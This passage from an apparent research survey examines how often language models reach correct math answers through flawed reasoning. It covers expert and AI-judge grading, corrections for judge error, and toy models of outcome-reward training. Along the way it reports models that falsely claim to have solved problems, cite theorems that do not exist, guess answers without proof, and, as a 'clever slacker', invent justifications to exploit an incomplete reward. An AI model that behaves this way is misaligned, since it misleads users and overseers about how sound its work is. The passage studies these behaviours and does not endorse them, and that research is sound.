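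The exact share of right answers with invalid proofs is uncertain because the loss can be read in two ways. If 59.5% is a share of all o3's answers and the loss was just under 30 percentage points, o3 answered about 89% of the problems correctly, and about a third of those answers had invalid proofs. If the loss is instead a percentage of o3's right answers, a little under 30% of them had invalid proofs. For Gemini, the share is 8% or 9% under either reading.

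When a model's answer was wrong, the team let it try again until it got the answer right. On hard problems, this gave the model more chances to reach the right answer by luck, so the flawed share is probably higher than it would be for first attempts. When two judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, from which the team estimated an error rate of about 5% per judge. Most disagreements arose because one judge had missed a mistake, so the true number of bad proofs is probably somewhat higher than the published number.

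Even so, Gemini's 8% is far below the shares of around 90% that were common on IneqMath. A correct answer is stronger evidence of sound work on AIME problems than on inequality problems. A typical AIME answer is a whole number that is hard to find without doing most of the derivation, while a single well-chosen substitution can give the best constant in an inequality. Among the contest problems, the judges rejected more proofs for harder problems, and geometry had the highest rate of bad proofs of the four main subjects.

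The models also rank differently on the two datasets. On IneqMath, o3 had a much lower flawed share than o4-mini, but its proofs on the contest problems were notably worse than o4-mini's. The token limit on IneqMath may explain part of the reversal. Either way, a model's flawed share on one set of problems can't be assumed to hold on another.

### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

The best-known human grading of 2025 used problems written to require proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) began testing reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of the problems' release. They later added newer models, for a total of eleven. Each model attempted each problem four times. Two judges independently marked every solution out of 7, so the maximum score across the six problems was 42.

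The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, averaging 12.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. None of the other seven models averaged more than 2.0, and only one of their 168 solutions received full marks. Of the top four, only Gemini was available before the problems became public, so the other three may have been trained on them.

Problem 5 illustrates the distance between an answer and a proof. It concerns the numbers in row n of Pascal's triangle, where each number is the sum of the two above it. Raising these n + 1 numbers to the power k and averaging the results gives

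$$\frac{\binom{n}{0}^k+\binom{n}{1}^k+\dots+\binom{n}{n}^k}{n+1}.$$

The task is to find every positive integer k that makes this average an integer in every row. Row 2 is 1, 2, 1, so its average is (2ᵏ + 2)/3, which is an integer exactly when k is even. This rules out every odd k and suggests the right answer, all even k. The hard part is proving that every even k works in every row. No model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on the problem.

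The reasoning model QwQ correctly concluded that all even numbers work but gave 2 as its final answer. Developers who train on outcome rewards usually tell the model to put its answer in a box so that a program can find it. QwQ seems to have treated the box as a place for a single integer, although the problem didn't require one. Petrov and colleagues blamed the training method, which is plausible, but they didn't test that explanation.

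The most common failure was flawed logic, such as an unjustified step. Several models also assumed that a pattern in small cases held in general, and o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial. When Gemini was stuck, it tended to cite theorems that don't exist. All four of its attempts at Problem 6 cited works that the judges couldn't find.

The models rarely said that they couldn't solve a problem. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved one, but Petrov and colleagues noted only two cases in which a model didn't claim success, both by o3 on Problem 2. Similarly, in the larger *Open Proof Corpus*, models said they couldn't solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and o3 wrote all but five of those.

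These scores don't show that the same models earned their high marks on AIME through bad reasoning, because a proof contest demands more than an answer contest. The USAMO problems are harder, the solver must cover every case, and graders mark the argument. A student who can't prove a difficult theorem may still solve an easier problem well.

For example, the same group of researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on both kinds of contest. It earned about 25% of the marks on the USAMO, but judges accepted the proofs behind more than 90% of its correct answers on the short-answer contests. An estimate based on its olympiad score would have greatly overstated how many of its correct answers came from flawed reasoning. The olympiad grading measured how well models prove hard statements, and it is relevant here mainly because people so often cite it when discussing flawed correct answers.

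Training may still have contributed to the contrast between the two kinds of contest. Hsu, a researcher interviewed by Scientific American, said that earlier reasoning models were very good at tasks that are easy to verify, such as problems with one correct number. Training on answer keys could explain this, but so could proofs being harder to learn.

### Mathematicians reading raw traces

In the olympiad grading, the judges saw only the finished solutions, not the longer reasoning traces that came before them. In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI studied 29 raw traces that OpenAI had provided from o3-mini-high. The traces were attempts at FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems whose answers a program can check. Fourteen mathematicians read the traces, 13 of which ended in a correct answer.

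The mathematicians rated how closely each successful trace followed the solution that the problem's author intended. Epoch AI used "cheesing" to mean that the model in effect guessed the answer and skipped part of the intended reasoning. This happened in a substantial minority of the 13 traces (at most six), although the FrontierMath problem writers had tried to make the answers impossible to guess.

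In one case, the model noticed a pattern, formed a correct conjecture and used it to get the right answer. Only the full trace could show that it never tried to prove the conjecture. One reader said the model fell well short of a human mathematician here, since a mathematician would follow up a discovery by looking for a proof.

Cheesing is a broader category than invalid reasoning, because a solver can avoid the intended route by finding a legitimate shortcut. Relying on an unproved conjecture leaves a real gap in an argument, though many working mathematicians do this while they explore. About 75% of the 29 traces contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms and formulas, but that figure includes the 16 failures. The report is better evidence of how a model guesses than of how often it does, because there are so few successes and no information about how OpenAI chose the traces.

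### Proof scores since 2025

Newer models have surpassed the 2025 USAMO scores. Within months of that grading, experimental models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at that summer's IMO, as Popular Science reported in *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4 scored 40 out of 42 points (95.24%), according to Enterprise DNA. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47%. Petrov and colleagues' claim that language models are far from rigorous olympiad-level reasoning was reasonable in early 2025 but is now false of the best models.

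Cheap models have also improved. In a test by the coding-tool company Cline, a run of DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 out of 42 on the 2026 IMO problems, one point above the gold cutoff, for 12 cents. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that this was the cheapest gold-level result among the eight models tested.

The 2025 and 2026 USAMO scores are not exactly comparable. People graded the 2025 proofs, while a jury of three AI models graded the 2026 proofs, and AI graders can be too generous. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) still describes proof checking as relying mainly on experts. But lenient grading alone can't explain a rise from 30% to 95%, especially since the same jury gave Claude Opus 4.6 less than half of the available marks.

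The largest set of human grading results for more recent models comes from university mathematics. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected proofs by five models for 272 advanced undergraduate and early graduate problems. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass, which allowed for minor gaps in the explanation. Gemini 3.0 Pro passed on 86.4% of the problems and GPT-5 Pro on 76.8%. The rate across all five models was 67.7%.

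Results varied widely by subject:

| Model | Differential equations | Combinatorics | Graph theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 100% | 72.7% | 89.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 27.3% | 15.8% |

Many proofs about differential equations follow a known method, while combinatorics often requires the solver to construct something new. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the difference to this, though they also suggest that the models' training data may have included more text on some subjects than on others. The graph theory figures come from only 19 problems, so each problem changes the pass rate by about five percentage points.

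Some of the failures were hard to spot. In analysis, the branch of mathematics that makes calculus rigorous, many proofs scored 0.75 because they were well organised and plausible but had a fatal gap. A typical mistake was to confuse pointwise convergence, where a sequence of functions approaches its limit at each point separately, with uniform convergence, where it does so everywhere at the same rate. On a problem about algorithms, models assumed that a graph was finite so that their induction would end, although the problem allowed infinite graphs. In the graph theory set, they assumed the correspondence they should have verified.

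QEDBench does not give a flawed share, because its problems require proofs and have no separate answer score. The confound in the olympiad results applies here too, so Gemini 3.0 Pro's failure on 13.6% of the proofs doesn't mean 13.6% of its correct short answers are unjustified. The models date from 2025. A model that returned no proof after several attempts received a zero, so some failures may reflect time limits rather than bad mathematics.

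Better proof-writing should lower the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning on problems of a given difficulty, since a model that can prove its answer has less need to guess. But the 2025 gaps on IneqMath and the contest problems may not have narrowed by as much as olympiad scores have risen. Those gaps were measured on models such as o1 and o3, and finding out how much they have narrowed would require the same double scoring of current models.

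Some evaluations now require sound reasoning as well as a correct answer. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) compare the style of proofs on 382 competition problems with checkable answers. They count a solution as correct only if its answer is right and an AI judge finds each step justified, so that lucky solutions don't count toward a model's accuracy.

There is also evidence that the strongest models have become more likely to acknowledge what they haven't proved. The evaluation platform MathArena, run by several of the researchers behind the 2025 olympiad grading, has retired its competition benchmarks because they became too easy for models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes the replacements, which draw on recent research papers. One of them, BrokenArXiv, asks models to prove false statements, such as that in some finite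 group of odd order, two randomly chosen elements commute with probability exactly 1/17. Since any claimed proof must be wrong, a judge only has to decide whether the model claimed to have one.

On the August 2026 problems, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement. On ArXivMath, a companion set of research questions with definite answers, it presented every one of its wrong answers as a guess. The models of early 2025, by contrast, almost always claimed success. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on the platform, still sometimes claimed proofs of false statements. A labeled guess is much less likely to mislead a reader than a guess presented as a proof, but ArXivMath scores only the final answer, so a lucky guess earns the same credit as a full derivation.

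## Estimates by AI judges, and why they disagree

Expert graders can compare a handful of finished models, but they can't keep up with a training run. Mang and colleagues trained their small model with an outcome reward for 200 updates with a batch size of 512, so it wrote at least 100,000 solutions during training. To estimate Verified Pass@1024, they also sampled 2,048 solutions to each problem, or 61,440 per model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. If one in ten of those had the correct answer and a person spent ten minutes reading each correct one, the reading would take about 1,000 hours. Researchers who study training therefore leave most of the checking to AI judges.

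### Estimates that seem to conflict

Before starting their own training, Ding and colleagues had a judge check three models' solutions with correct answers and found that 20–40% were flawed. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reported that 18.2% of the steps in such solutions were wrong. But *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found hardly any mismatch between answers and reasoning on MATH-500, a set of 500 high-school competition problems. The table also includes the judge's result from Mang and colleagues' study, which covers part of MATH-500.

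| Study | Models | Problems | Judge | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base, Llama3.3-70B-Instruct, Qwen3-1.7B | DAPO-Math | Qwen3-32B | Flawed solutions, as a share of correct answers | 20–40% |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-8B without its thinking mode | DAPO-Math | A separate language model | Wrong steps, as a share of steps in correct-answer solutions | 18.2% |
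| Wang and colleagues | Several | MATH-500 | Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reference solution | Mismatch between answer and reasoning | "Extremely low" |
| Mang and colleagues | Two trained versions of Qwen3-4B-Base | Part of MATH-500 | Gemini 2.5 Pro with the final answer | Flawed solutions, as a share of correct answers | 30% |

Only the first of Ding and colleagues' three models is a base model (one without instruction tuning). Developers had already tuned the other two. The 20–40% range therefore describes models before this particular training run, some of which may have learned from outcome rewards earlier.

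The 18.2% is a share of steps, so its denominator differs from those of the other two numerical results, and it can't be ranked as the lowest of the three. Xie and colleagues' sample contained 388 solutions with correct answers, and 350 of their 1,928 steps were wrong. These errors appeared in 194 solutions, or 50%, which is a higher share than any Ding and colleagues found. The errors were clustered, since about 63% of solutions of this length would contain one if each step had an independent 18.2% chance of being wrong.

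Problem difficulty explains some of the remaining spread. DAPO-Math, a large set of competition problems that developers often use for RLVR, includes many problems harder than those in MATH-500. Ding and colleagues found that flawed solutions made up the largest share of correct answers on problems a model rarely solved. Human annotators also found in ProcessBench that this share rose with difficulty. But difficulty can't explain why two teams working on DAPO-Math got 20–40% and 50%, or why Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 30% in one study of MATH-500 problems and almost none in another.

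### Strict and lenient judges

A judge's verdict depends heavily on its instructions. Mang and colleagues told Gemini to look for "errors, logical flaws, or imprecise points" and listed typical symptoms of their six kinds of flaw. Under these instructions, a solution can fail for an omission that many teachers would overlook, such as not stating that a divisor isn't zero. However, the prompt also told Gemini to excuse mistakes that the model writing the solution later corrects.

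Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, measured how much the judge's instructions matter. They gave six models Olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded and compared three prompts. They mainly measured balanced accuracy, the average of how often a judge accepts sound proofs and how often it rejects flawed ones. Random guessing scores 50%. The strictest prompt made the judge examine the proof step by step. Most of the models then accepted almost no flawed proofs, but they also rejected many sound ones, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%. The researchers suspect that a judge working line by line can miss how the rest of the proof resolves an apparent problem.

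Judges can also be too lenient. Naik and colleagues describe a judge that identified a missing case in a proof, worked out its own justification and accepted the proof as complete. Another repeated an invalid combination of inequalities from the proof and declared it correct. They developed several prompts in response, including one that instructs the judge to try repairing the proof and to reject it if it needs any repair.

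### Judges with a reference solution

Wang and colleagues gave Gemini a correct solution to compare with the model's. They mainly study a different task, in which a model reads two chatbot responses, writes a critique and says which response is better. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, compared with 44% for a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference from mathematics to the number of possible answers. A model that guesses between two responses is right half the time, but it is unlikely to guess the answer to a competition problem.

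That is a good explanation for the high rate on preferences, but it doesn't show that the rate in mathematics is near zero. Human annotators found flawed reasoning behind 14% of correct answers to MATH problems in the miracle-steps study and 19% in ProcessBench. Some of the gap may arise because Wang and colleagues' study included stronger solvers, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judge could also have missed flaws. If a solution follows the reference but leaves out a justification, a judge can easily overlook the omission because the reference supplies what is missing.

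On the critique task, a reference made judges much more accurate. The researchers labelled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect and asked language models to do the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 36 right on its own and 45 when it scored each critique by how well its main points matched those of a human critique. GPT-4o mini improved from 13 correct, far worse than guessing, to 36. The sample is small and contains no mathematical solutions, so it doesn't show how much references help on MATH-500.

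### How often the judges are wrong

The best validation of an AI judge comes from the miracle-steps study, where human annotators and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the same 859 solutions that had reached correct answers.

| | Gemini: sound | Gemini: flawed |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans: sound** | 462 | 93 |
| **Humans: flawed** | 9 | 295 |

Mang and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.90 for Gemini at detecting sound solutions. F1 combines precision, the share of a judge's detections that are right, with recall, the share of real cases that it detects. The same table gives an F1 of 0.85 for detecting flawed solutions.

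Gemini flagged sound solutions more often than it missed flawed ones. It caught 295 of the 304 flawed solutions (97%) but also flagged 93 of the 555 sound ones (17%). The paper says Gemini makes "very few spurious accusations", but almost a quarter of its accusations were against solutions that humans considered sound. As a result, Gemini classed 45% of all solutions as flawed, while humans classed 35% as flawed. Some of the 93 may contain real flaws that the annotators missed, as human graders did in the Open Proof Corpus, so the true false-alarm rate could be lower than 17%.

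Smaller judges have the same tendency. Ding and colleagues built a test called FlawedPositiveBench from the ProcessBench solutions with correct answers, using the human labels as the standard. Many models were over-critical, with high recall and low precision, including Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a large model built specifically to score steps. These judges often objected to trivial matters such as an unsimplified fraction. Qwen3-32B, the judge behind the 20–40% estimate, was more accurate than the lightweight models, but a 4-billion-parameter judge that the team trained on its labels outperformed it.

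An AI judge can correctly call a solution flawed but object to the wrong step. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) describes a manual check of 90 solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. All 90 had correct answers, but a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had flagged an error in each. The researchers read the first flagged step in each solution.

| What the flagged step contained | Share of the 90 |
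|---|---|
| A real error that the solution never corrected | 35.6% |
| A real error that the solution corrected later | 8.9% |
| Correct reasoning | 23.3% |
| A plan or a restatement of the problem | 18.9% |
| A harmless fault in how the text was split into steps | 13.3% |

In one real error, the model was looking for the line through the two points where a pair of circles meet. It found the origin, wrongly said that the circles don't meet there and discarded it. The slope still came out right because the line does pass through the origin. The judge also flagged a correct step that only substituted x = 4 into an expression.

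Altogether, 44.4% of the steps the judge flagged contained a real error. This is the judge's precision on one mix of problems. It can't be used to estimate the share of all correct answers that were flawed, because the researchers didn't read the solutions the judge had passed.

Newer models are better judges but still far from perfect. In tests by Naik and colleagues, average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The main difference was that small models accepted more flawed proofs than large ones. They were also less consistent when asked about the same proof three times. On one of the three datasets, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2% when it judged each proof 12 times, using eight different prompts, and a proof was accepted only if at least eight verdicts were favourable.

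These judges had no reference solution, which makes the test realistic for new mathematics but harder than checking a textbook problem. On two of the datasets, a proof counted as flawed unless it earned full marks, so some "flawed" proofs had only minor faults.

### Correcting for judge error

If a judge's error rates are known, the true share of flawed solutions can be calculated from the share the judge reports. For example, if 100 of 1,000 correct answers have flawed reasoning, the true share is 10%. A judge that catches 80% of the flawed solutions and wrongly flags 15% of the sound ones will flag 80 flawed solutions and 135 sound ones, and report a flawed share of 21.5%.

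In general, let p be the true flawed share, s the share of flawed solutions that the judge catches and f its false-alarm rate. The reported share r is

$$r = sp + f(1-p),$$

and solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example, it gives p = (0.215 − 0.15)/(0.80 − 0.15) = 0.10, the correct rate.

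The result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. With the reported share fixed at 21.5% and the catch rate at 80%, the corrected share changes as follows:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected flawed share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 26.9% |
| 5% | 22.0% |
| 10% | 16.4% |
| 15% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 2.5% |
| 25% | −6.4% (impossible) |

The catch rate matters much less than the false-alarm rate. With false alarms at 15%, raising the catch rate from 80% to 90% lowers the corrected share only from 10.0% to 8.7%. When flawed solutions are rare, the judge sees many more sound solutions that it could wrongly flag than flawed ones that it could miss.

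A small validation set is therefore of little use for measuring a low flawed share. If a team estimates a false-alarm rate of 15% from 50 sound solutions, the 95% confidence interval extends about 10 percentage points in each direction, so the corrected share in the example could be anywhere from zero to 22%.

The last column below corrects the share Gemini reported for each problem set in the miracle-steps data, using Gemini's overall catch rate of 97.0% and false-alarm rate of 16.8%.

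| Problems | Humans | Gemini | Gemini, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 14% | 30% | 16% |
| AIME | 41% | 51% | 42% |
| AMC | 45% | 52% | 44% |
| OlympiadBench | 53% | 58% | 51% |

The uncorrected figure for MATH is more than double the human one, while the one for OlympiadBench is only slightly too high. False alarms inflate the estimate most where flawed solutions are rarest, so they make the rate of flawed solutions appear to rise less with difficulty than it does. The corrected figures all come within about two points of the human ones. This isn't a fully independent test, because the error rates used in the correction come from the same solutions.

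The true share is also hard to infer from the 20–40% range, because the correction depends on the judge's error rates. If Qwen3-32B had Gemini's error rates, a reported 20% would correspond to a true share of 4%, and a reported 40% to 29%. If its false-alarm rate were lower, the corrected figures would be much closer to the reported ones.

Wang and colleagues' near-zero share means either that flaws were rare or that the judge missed most of them. False alarms can't explain it, because they only raise the reported share. If the true share were 14%, as human annotators found on MATH for a weaker model, a judge that reported 2% could have caught at most one in seven flawed solutions.

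### Comparisons that survive judge error

A judge that misestimates the share of flawed solutions can still rank two models correctly if its error rates are the same for both and it flags flawed solutions more often than sound ones. The reported difference is then the true difference multiplied by s − f. With the rates in the example, a true gap of 10 points appears as 6.5. Relative changes are less reliable. If training halves the true share from 20% to 10%, the reported share falls from 28% to 21.5%, a reduction of less than a quarter.

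The weak point is the assumption of equal error rates. Mang and colleagues checked it for their two models, one trained with an outcome reward and the other with a process reward. Gemini's false-alarm rates were close, at 16% and 17%, but it missed 8 of 152 flawed solutions by the first model and only 1 of 153 by the second. Humans judged 38% of the first model's solutions and 33% of the second's to be flawed, a difference of about 4 points. Gemini's judgments gave a difference of about 1 point. In this case the judge's errors hid part of the second model's advantage, though the difference between the models is within sampling error.

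A change in writing style could also create an apparent difference between models that doesn't exist. Suppose two models both have a true flawed share of 10%, but one writes so tersely that the judge's false-alarm rate rises from 15% to 20%. Its reported share becomes 26% instead of 21.5%. Length also matters when a judge checks each step separately. If it wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, independently of one another, it will flag about 10% of sound five-step solutions and 64% of sound fifty-step ones. Training often changes how much a model writes, so a study that tracks the flawed share over a training run needs human checks of both early and late solutions.

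Comparisons between problem sets also require checking the judge on each set. Gemini's error rates were fairly stable in the miracle-steps study, but other judges do worse on harder problems. On ProcessBench, where a judge must also locate the first error, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 93.2 on grade-school problems and 82.4 on the hardest set. The 7-billion-parameter judge from the manual check scored 75.5 and 56.6 on the same two sets.

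Absolute figures from different studies shouldn't be ranked unless each judge has been validated on similar solutions. Using the same judge model across studies isn't enough, as the two Gemini results on MATH-500 show. The judging procedure also affects performance. The same 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 54.5 on ProcessBench when it read each solution once, 64.8 when it examined the steps separately, and 73.7 when it also took a majority vote over repeated checks.

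Under CoT-Pass@K, missed flaws become much more serious when a study samples many solutions per problem, because one missed flaw is enough for a false success. Gemini missed only 3% of flawed solutions in the miracle-steps study. But if a model produces 23 flawed solutions with the correct answer to one problem, and the judge's misses are independent, there is about a 50% chance that at least one passes. With 100, the chance is about 95%.

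## What theory says outcome rewards do to sound and flawed solutions

An outcome reward gives a sound solution and a flawed positive the same credit, but training can still change the quality of a model's reasoning, because most unsound traces end in a wrong answer and training makes wrong answers rarer. Several researchers have used simplified mathematical models to work out the consequences. These simplified models leave out most of what happens in a real training run, but they help to separate what the reward itself reinforces from what depends on other factors, such as the solutions the language model already tended to write.

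### A proof that training favours sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that GRPO favours sound traces, meaning logically accurate and complete ones, under two assumptions. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first assumption, which they call logical coherence, is that for a given problem, the chance α that a sound trace leads to the correct answer is greater than the chance β that an unsound one does. The second is that the model samples a large group of solutions that includes both correct and wrong answers. If the answers were all correct or all wrong, every advantage would be zero.

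The average reward on the problem is μ = pα + (1 − p)β. In a large group, the sample mean is close to μ and the standard deviation is close to a fixed value σ. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the expected advantage is (α − μ)/σ for a sound trace and (β − μ)/σ for an unsound one. Substituting the formula for μ gives

$$E[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad E[A \mid \text{unsound}] = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

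Because α is greater than β, sound traces have a positive expected advantage and unsound traces have a negative one. Wen and colleagues conclude that training makes sound traces steadily more likely.

For example, suppose 14% of a model's solutions to a problem are sound, 6% reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, and 80% give a wrong answer. Every sound solution gives the correct answer, so α is 1. Of the unsound solutions, 6 in 86 give the correct answer, so β is about 0.07. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The expected advantage is +2.0 for a sound solution and −0.33 for an unsound one, as the theorem predicts.

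The proof applies to any trait that makes a correct answer more likely, not only sound logic. If long traces are correct more often than short ones, for example, they have a positive expected advantage. Wen and colleagues use this to explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training, and they suggest it could also be why reasoning models write too much on simple problems.

Wen and colleagues concede that logical coherence may not always hold. A base model may have learned a false association that happens to give the right answer to some problem, and training could then strengthen it. Suppose half of the traces are sound, but only 70% of these earn the reward because the model sometimes copies its result wrongly or writes it in a form that the checker rejects. If the unsound traces mostly recall a memorized answer and earn the reward 90% of the time, the expected advantage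 is −0.25 for sound traces and +0.25 for unsound ones. The researchers think such cases may call for human feedback or training on solutions from another source.

A wrong answer key also reverses the signs, because sound solutions then get no reward. With a correct key and a reliable checker, α should be close to 1, because a valid and complete argument leads to the correct answer. The assumption is therefore plausible for most well-checked problems. The theorem covers only the problems used in training, and Wen and colleagues state that it doesn't guarantee better reasoning on others.

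### Splitting the unsound solutions in two

The expected advantage of −0.33 in the example is an average over unsound solutions that training pushes in opposite directions. Each flawed positive has an advantage of +2.0, the same as a sound solution, while each wrong answer has −0.5. The average is negative only because wrong answers are much more common than flawed positives, so the theorem's result about unsound traces mostly describes wrong answers.

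Following the example over many updates requires a rule for how probabilities change. The calculations from here on are toy-model derivations. They treat one problem in isolation and give each kind of solution a single probability. In the simplest rule, each update multiplies a solution's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, and then rescales everything so that the total is 100%. Natural policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that corrects for how often the model samples each solution, has this effect. In continuous time, a solution with probability pᵢ and reward rᵢ changes at the rate

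$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \mu).$$

Biologists call this the replicator equation and use it to describe how the fitter types in a population spread. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that some policy-gradient methods take the same form.

Sound solutions and flawed positives receive the same reward, so each update multiplies both by the same factor and their ratio stays at 7 to 3.

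| Accuracy | Sound | Flawed positive | Wrong answer | All unsound | Flawed share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (start) | 14% | 6% | 80% | 86% | 30% |
| 50% | 35% | 15% | 50% | 65% | 30% |
| 80% | 56% | 24% | 20% | 44% | 30% |
| 99% | 69.3% | 29.7% | 1% | 30.7% | 30% |

As accuracy approaches 100%, flawed positives rise from 6% to 30% of all outputs, while all unsound traces fall from 86% to 30%. In this model, the theorem is true, and so is the worry that outcome rewards reinforce bad reasoning. Someone who read every output would see the reasoning improve a great deal, but someone who read only the solutions with correct answers would see no change, because the flawed share of those stays at 30%.

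Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training as spurious routes to the answer become rarer, which would speed up the improvement. Here β rises instead, from 7% at the start to 97% when accuracy reaches 99%, because almost all the remaining unsound traces have the correct answer.

Price's equation, also from evolutionary biology, explains the result through covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together. When selection acts alone, a trait spreads in proportion to its covariance with fitness, which here is the reward. Over all the starting samples, soundness and reward have a covariance of 0.112, so soundness spreads. Among correct answers, the reward is always 1, so the covariance is zero and selection can't change the share with flawed reasoning. The full equation has another term for changes in the trait between generations, which this toy model leaves out.

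### When the more common route pulls ahead

Ordinary policy gradient doesn't correct for how often the model samples each solution, and this changes the result. Give each kind of solution a score θᵢ and let its probability be its share of the total after exponentiation, as in the softmax function that language models use to choose tokens:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}.$$

The gradient of the mean reward with respect to θᵢ is pᵢ(rᵢ − μ). A solution's score therefore rises faster if the model already writes it often, because it appears in more of the samples. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their scores. With a reward of 1 for both sound solutions and flawed positives, this gives

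$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_\text{sound}}{p_\text{flawed}} = (p_\text{sound}-p_\text{flawed})(1-\mu).$$

At the start of the example, the rate is (0.14 − 0.06) × 0.8 = 0.064. This is positive, so the lead of sound solutions over flawed positives grows. If flawed positives had started out more common than sound solutions, the rate would have been negative and the lead of flawed positives would have grown instead. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* proves that the ratio between two equally rewarded actions always moves in favour of the one that starts out more likely, and credits the first proof to Barzdukas and colleagues (2026). Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer effect.

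Solving the equations gives the flawed share at each level of accuracy. If r is the ratio of the more common correct route to the less common one, then

$$\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = K\,\frac{(r-1)^3(r+1)}{r^2},$$

where the starting mix determines the constant K (about 0.172 here). The table compares the original example with one in which the two correct routes swap places.

| Accuracy | Flawed share, starting from 14% sound and 6% flawed | Flawed share, starting from 6% sound and 14% flawed |
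|---|---|---|
| 20% (start) | 30% | 70% |
| 50% | 22% | 78% |
| 80% | 15% | 85% |
| 90% | 11% | 89% |
| 99% | 4% | 96% |

Both models start with the same accuracy and learn at the same pace, so their accuracy curves are identical. Someone who tracked only the reward could not tell which model was learning to reason.

In the second case, sound solutions rise from 6% of all outputs to about 12%, then fall below 4%. Their expected advantage is positive throughout, as the theorem requires, but their share later falls because the flawed route's score rises faster and the probabilities must add up to 100%. The signs of the advantages alone therefore don't establish Wen and colleagues' conclusion that sound traces become steadily more common. That conclusion holds under the multiplicative rule but can fail under the ordinary gradient. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't prevent the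 decline, because it scales all the updates on a problem equally and changes only the speed.

The result also depends on the number of different routes. If the 14% of sound solutions consist of three equally common methods with separate scores, each has a probability of less than 5%. A single guess with a probability of 6% is then the most common route, and its share of the correct answers grows. Under the multiplicative rule, this split would make no difference.

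If real training behaves like this, it should push the flawed share down on easy problems, where most correct solutions are sound, and up on problems where flawed solutions outnumber sound ones. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set in ProcessBench, annotators found slightly more flawed solutions than sound ones among the correct answers. But an average over many problems doesn't show which kind of solution is more common on each one, so it isn't enough to predict whether training would raise or lower the overall flawed share.

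The result of training depends on chance as well as on the starting point. The formulas use exact averages, but a real run learns from small groups of samples. In groups of eight drawn from the 14%, 6% and 80% mix, about 44% contain at least one sound solution and no flawed positive, while about 13% contain a flawed positive and no sound solution. An update on a group of the second kind reinforces only bad reasoning. In Geodesic's simulations, two equally rewarded actions began with equal probability, and different runs came to favour different actions depending on what they sampled early. Larger groups and smaller updates reduced the variation. Two training runs from the same model could therefore end with different flawed shares. Geodesic cautions that its toy models don't prove that language models behave this way, and a language model doesn't store one score for each kind of solution.

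### Incomplete rewards and small bonuses

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, studies which behaviours are optimal for a given reward, regardless of how training reaches them. In the three-class example, a model earns the maximum reward if it writes only sound solutions, only flawed positives or any mixture of the two. Xu uses the term "clever slacker" for a model that exploits what an incomplete reward leaves out, such as one that finds the answer by a shortcut and then makes up a plausible but false justification. The analysis shows that an outcome reward permits this behaviour, but not that training will produce it, because sound reasoning earns the same reward.

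Xu's analysis also shows that a small change to the reward can completely change which behaviour is optimal. If the reward for each action changes by at most ε, the best achievable total changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. But the behaviour that achieves this total may be entirely different. If sound solutions earn an extra 0.01, the optimal model writes only sound solutions. If short solutions earn the extra 0.01 instead, and flawed positives happen to be shorter, the optimal model writes only flawed positives.

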